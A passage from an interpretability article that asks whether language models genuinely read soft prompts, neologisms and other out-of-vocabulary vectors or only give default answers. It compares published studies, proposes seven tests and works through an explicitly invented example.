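The simplest version of this explanation, that the model bases its description on what it has already written, can't cover every case. Gemma could describe itself as admiring because its reply already contains compliments. But when the first word of a reply is already accurate, such as "detailed" for the long-text neologism, the model has not yet displayed any behaviour. The explanation also fails for "Please respond in Spanish", because the model wrote it in English. And if displaying the behaviour were enough, the model should have described Maher's prepended vectors for "Be concise" about as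 well as the contextualized ones, since both changed its behaviour by nearly the same amount.

It is harder to rule out that the vector makes related words more likely everywhere. A vector that prepares the model to write Spanish might also raise the probability of the word "Spanish", and the model would then say it when asked about its instructions. An ordinary word's embedding is similar in that it also affects the output only through its effects on later layers, but those effects depend on the sentence, so "not brief" does not lead to a brief answer.

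Neologisms partly pass this test. Hewitt and colleagues trained vectors only on the positive request, then tried "Give me a not ★ answer". On average, about a quarter of the behaviour remained. Park and colleagues found that Mistral explained a topic more technically for "not ★" than for ★, and most technically for "anti-★". If ★ were only a fixed push towards simple language, adding "not" or "anti-" would not have reversed its effect.

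A model might describe the behaviour perfectly without access to the vector. Anyone who read a few of its short replies could guess "be concise". In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison by fine-tuning models to explain their own internal workings or those of another model. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. Hewitt, Ramati and Maher report no such comparison for trained vectors. A second model would have to guess the instruction from the replies alone. To show that access to the vector helped, the first model's description would have to be better than that guess.

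## How to tell a reading of the vector from a default answer

A sensible reply to a prompt containing an out-of-vocabulary vector may be a default answer rather than a reading of the vector. How we should interpret the reply also depends on how we understand a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Each of the four main views of that behaviour has trouble explaining at least one result.

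### Four views of the response

The most sceptical view is that the response is an accident of the architecture and the random starting weights, because training never corrected the model's output for such inputs. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made this argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* about methods that explain a classifier's decision. These methods replace a word with a mask token or a vector of zeros and treat the fall in the model's confidence as the word's importance.

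In an example from Hase and colleagues, BERT learns to label single words as positive or negative and never receives the mask token during this training. Suppose it gives "negative" a probability of 95% for "awful" and 60% for the mask token. The importance of "awful" is the difference, 35 points. If the same training from another random start gives 20% for the mask token, the importance is 75 points, although both models learned the same thing about "awful". Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", because people expect them to show what the model learned from data.

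Their remedy is to remove words at random during training too. This raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing words and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary inputs. Explanations are often scored by how much the model's confidence falls when the important words are removed. The remedy lowered this score by up to 24 points for one search method, so part of the original score had come from the inputs being unfamiliar. But the remedy produces a different model, so we can't use it to interpret an existing model's responses.

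If the response is an accident, models with different random initializations should respond differently, as the five small transformers of Tong and colleagues did at larger distances. The definition a model gives for a random point also shouldn't be stable, but in *Mapping the semantic void III*, moving the point slightly usually left the definition unchanged. The result from Kaplan and colleagues is the hardest to explain as an accident, because their frozen model wrote out thousands of different words from hidden states it had never received as inputs. Even an accidental response is a fact about the model. Hase and colleagues accept that when a replacement changes a trained model's prediction, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change.

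The response may instead show the model's defaults. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that as inputs became less familiar, a network's predictions often moved towards the best answer it could give without seeing the input. For a classifier whose training photographs were 70% cats, this is a 70% probability of "cat". Unfamiliar inputs overlapped less with the directions that the weight matrices respond to, so the signal from them shrank in the later layers and the network's fixed biases made up most of the output.

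In a language model, the equivalent default would be the best continuation given only the rest of the prompt, which is roughly what GPT-J wrote for the empty string. The mechanism may differ, since normalisation layers restore a vector's length and Llama models have no bias terms. If models fall back on this default, their replies to very different vectors should converge. *Mapping the semantic void II* found that GPT-J's definitions converged at both extremes of distance from the centroid but varied most at distances of 5 to 10. Vectors found by optimisation fit the view even less well, because one can make a model recite hundreds of random words. Kang and colleagues also found an exception for adversarial inputs, which people construct to cause errors.

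A more optimistic view is that the model extends what it has learned in a structured way. Its layers respond to directions, so a new combination of familiar directions should produce a combination of familiar responses. Marro and colleagues replaced the ★ in "Alice bought some ★ at the" with vectors between "apples" and "bananas", and Llama 3 continued the sentence as if the vector were an ordinary noun. If this view is right, a blend's properties should change in an orderly way as it moves from one word to the other, and models that have learned more should handle blends better. Backour's results count against the second prediction, because larger models jumped more abruptly between the two words. A defender could reply that treating a vector as the nearest word is also a structured extension, but that would mean the space between words contains no new meanings.

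The last view is that a vector's effects across contexts determine its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues base neologisms on the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) connects token embeddings with an old philosophical dispute about how much of a word's meaning on a particular occasion comes from the word and how much from its context. If effects determine meaning, it isn't surprising that the words nearest a soft prompt can describe a different task from the one it was trained for. The view also fits a neologism that Hewitt and colleagues trained on answers about islands, which scored 1.89 out of 2 on 100 new instructions, compared with 0.4 for the model's normal answers.

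If a vector's meaning lies in its effects, it is hard to decide which effects count. Placing random vectors beside a programming problem raised accuracy, but it would be odd to say that the vectors meant "write better code". A defender of this view could count only effects that combine with other words as a word's effects do, so that "not ★", where ★ is the vector, changes the reply in the right direction. This would exclude the vectors that Tarasov and colleagues trained to reproduce a text, because those vectors disrupted other tasks.

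A model's answers may be readings of the vector in some cases and default answers in others. On Watkins's line through "broccoli", the definitions near the centroid and far beyond the word look like default answers, while those in between clearly depend on the word.

### Real mechanisms and dormant ones

Researchers who edit vectors in the middle of a network face the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several standard methods produce vectors unlike those from ordinary inputs. They built a tiny network to show why this can matter. Its input is a vector (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), and it has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

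- unit 1 = 0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5
- unit 2 = *b* − 0.5
- unit 3 = *a* + *b* − *c* − *d*

The network outputs "class A" if any unit is active. The edit adds the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B vector.

| Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
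| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both edited vectors are unnatural, and both change the answer to A, but they do so through different units, which the answers alone don't show. Edited B2 works through unit 1, which A1 also activates, so this edit reveals a mechanism that the network uses on natural vectors. Edited B1 works through unit 3, which none of the four natural vectors activates.

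An unnatural vector can be informative because the model's weights haven't changed, and a unit responds to whatever part of the vector matches its pattern. The unnatural part is harmless if it doesn't affect later steps, but misleading if it activates a dormant pathway, and the effects may appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context value and a third class, edited B1 still gave A at low values but switched to the third class above 0.75. Natural vectors don't give that class at any value below 1.

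Optimisation makes this more likely, because it selects for the right output however the network produces it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes directions that combine two parts of a network's activity. One part varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but normally doesn't vary. Copying activity along the combined direction from one run to another lets variation in the first part change the second. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from that paper in which copying along a single direction reduced the model's preference for an answer by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer's output increased it by 8%. It adds that such an edit is no longer than the natural difference in activity between the two runs, so checking its length would not reveal the problem.

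Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition. They attribute the practical cases to Makelov and colleagues' training and evaluation methods.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked this by planting hidden pathways in four language models and running 1.4 million edits. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching one off showed whether an edit had depended on it. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", gradient descent readily found the planted pathways. When these caused visibly unusual activity in single units, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successful edits. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful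 standard edits relied on such activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task relied on unusual activity, but without a planted pathway nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

These edits all took place inside the network, but a soft prompt or a neologism may also work through a pathway that no ordinary word activates.

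### Seven tests

The following tests help separate these possibilities. They run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

1. Leave the slot empty. Run the same prompt without the vector and compare the probabilities as well as the top replies. Even the punctuation should stay the same. In *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, GPT-4's base model often completed a definition with the Latter-day Saints when the prompt had double quotation marks, but never with single ones. If a model describes a vector taken from another text, it should also try to do so from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks the vectors seemed to add nothing.

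2. Try random vectors with the same statistics. Length alone is not enough. The random soft prompts in *From Noise to Diversity* use one mean and one variance for all dimensions. In GPT-J, such a vector would probably be nearly at right angles to the centroid, while a typical word has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with it. A closer match is *c* + *Lz*, rescaled to the tested vector's length. Here *c* is the centroid, *z* is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and *L* is a matrix chosen so that the components vary together as they do in real embeddings. With 99 such vectors, a tested vector that was no different from them would have a 1% chance of showing the largest effect. The choice of control can decide the result: Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that one apparently abnormal effect was no longer abnormal against a better baseline.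 For a trained vector, a vector trained in the same way for an unrelated purpose is a useful second control.

3. Ask the model to repeat the vector as a word. Success is strong evidence if the prompt leaves thousands of words possible. Failure is weaker evidence, because the vector may stand for something that has no single word.

4. Put the same vector in different prompts. The questions should have different answers under the rival interpretations, which "Are ★ a fruit?" does not for apples and bananas. Watkins tried three wordings and found similar themes, but drew new random points for each, so the experiment can't show whether any one point kept its meaning. Negations and comparisons are especially useful here.

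5. Replace the vector with the model's description of it. If the behaviour survives, the description captures something that matters. If it doesn't, the description may still be correct, as "lengthy" was.

6. Compare the activity inside the network with activity from real text. The place to look is after the vector has had its effect. Liu and Chen took pairs of successful edits, one that depended on a planted pathway and one that didn't. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from natural vectors rated the wrong one as more unusual in only 21% to 46% of pairs, worse than guessing. A better method was to rerun the model with every later unit held within its normal range for that answer, and see how much of the effect disappeared. This picked out the wrong one in 82% to 100% of pairs if the pathway caused unusual activity in single units. If only the combination of units was unusual,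 the method was often close to guessing. Stability is another clue. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that vectors from real text lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and that artificial vectors built to resemble them do not.

7. Repeat the procedure in other models. The vector itself can't simply be copied, because each model has its own embedding space. A copy of the same model with a different random start would be the best test of whether the response is an accident. Agreement between models isn't enough on its own, because they can share a default answer, as many of Watkins's models did for the empty string.

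### The main studies compared

In the table, "passed" means the result is evidence that the model used information specific to the vector. A dash means the test was not done, as far as the published results show, and "n/a" means the test doesn't apply. For soft tokens, the baseline is the most probable token alone instead of an empty slot.

| Study | Empty slot | Random vectors | Repeat | Other prompts | Description | Inner activity | Other models |
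|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins: random points | Failed | n/a | – | Mixed | – | – | Passed |
| Karidi and colleagues: pseudowords | – | Passed | – | Mixed | – | – | – |
| Marro and colleagues: points between words | – | – | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | Mixed |
| *From Noise to Diversity*: trained soft prompts | Mixed | Mixed | – | – | – | – | Mixed |
| Wu and colleagues: soft tokens | Failed | – | – | – | – | Mixed | Mixed |
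| Kaplan and colleagues: hidden states | – | – | Passed | – | n/a | Mixed | Passed |
| Kuratov, Tarasov and colleagues: stored texts | Passed | – | Passed | Failed | n/a | – | Passed |
| Hewitt and colleagues: neologisms | Passed | – | – | Passed | Mixed | – | Passed |
| Maher: soft prompts in sentences | – | – | – | Passed | – | Mixed | – |

Some entries combine several studies. Mehta and colleagues supplied the second model for hidden states, and Park and colleagues supplied the one for neologisms. "Mixed" also covers different situations. In Marro and colleagues' study, for example, the models repeated the two original fruits, which shows that they used the vector but not that the vector meant something new.

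The number of passes is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues' row has only two passes, but their repetition test had thousands of possible answers and a known correct one, which makes it more convincing than several tests with two possible answers each. The biggest gap is in the column for random vectors. We know that a neologism changes the model's behaviour as intended, but without that control we don't know how often the model would describe an arbitrary vector similarly in the same sentence.

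### An invented case

In this invented example, a team trains a vector ★ in the request "Give me a ★ description of the town", using answers that mention smells. The vector starts as the embedding of "plain". When asked for a one-word meaning of ★, the model writes "vivid". When asked for a synonym, it writes "scented".

About 4% of the model's sentences mention a smell when the request doesn't contain ★, and 61% do when it does. When any of 99 matched random vectors replaces ★, the share is never above 9%, so the effect is specific to this vector. But the model also calls 41 of the random vectors "vivid", and none of them "scented". When the team asks the model to repeat ★, it writes "plain".

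The team then asks which of two things is more ★, such as a rose or a brick. The model chooses the one with the stronger smell in 88 of 100 pairs. The phrase "a description that is not ★" lowers the share of sentences about smells to 6%. Replacing ★ with "scented" gives 38%, which is 60% of the way from 4% to 61%. When the team holds the later units within their normal range for writing about smells, the share falls from 61% to 52%. About 84% of the effect remains, although an unusual combination of normal values could still be involved.

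In a second model, a vector trained the same way also fills the descriptions with smells, but the model gets only 49 of the 100 comparisons right.

The team can conclude that the first model uses ★ much like a word for having a smell, including in sentences unlike those in training. "Vivid" was a default answer, and "plain" was left over from the vector's starting point. The second model's vector changes how the model writes, but there is no evidence that the model can use the vector as a word.
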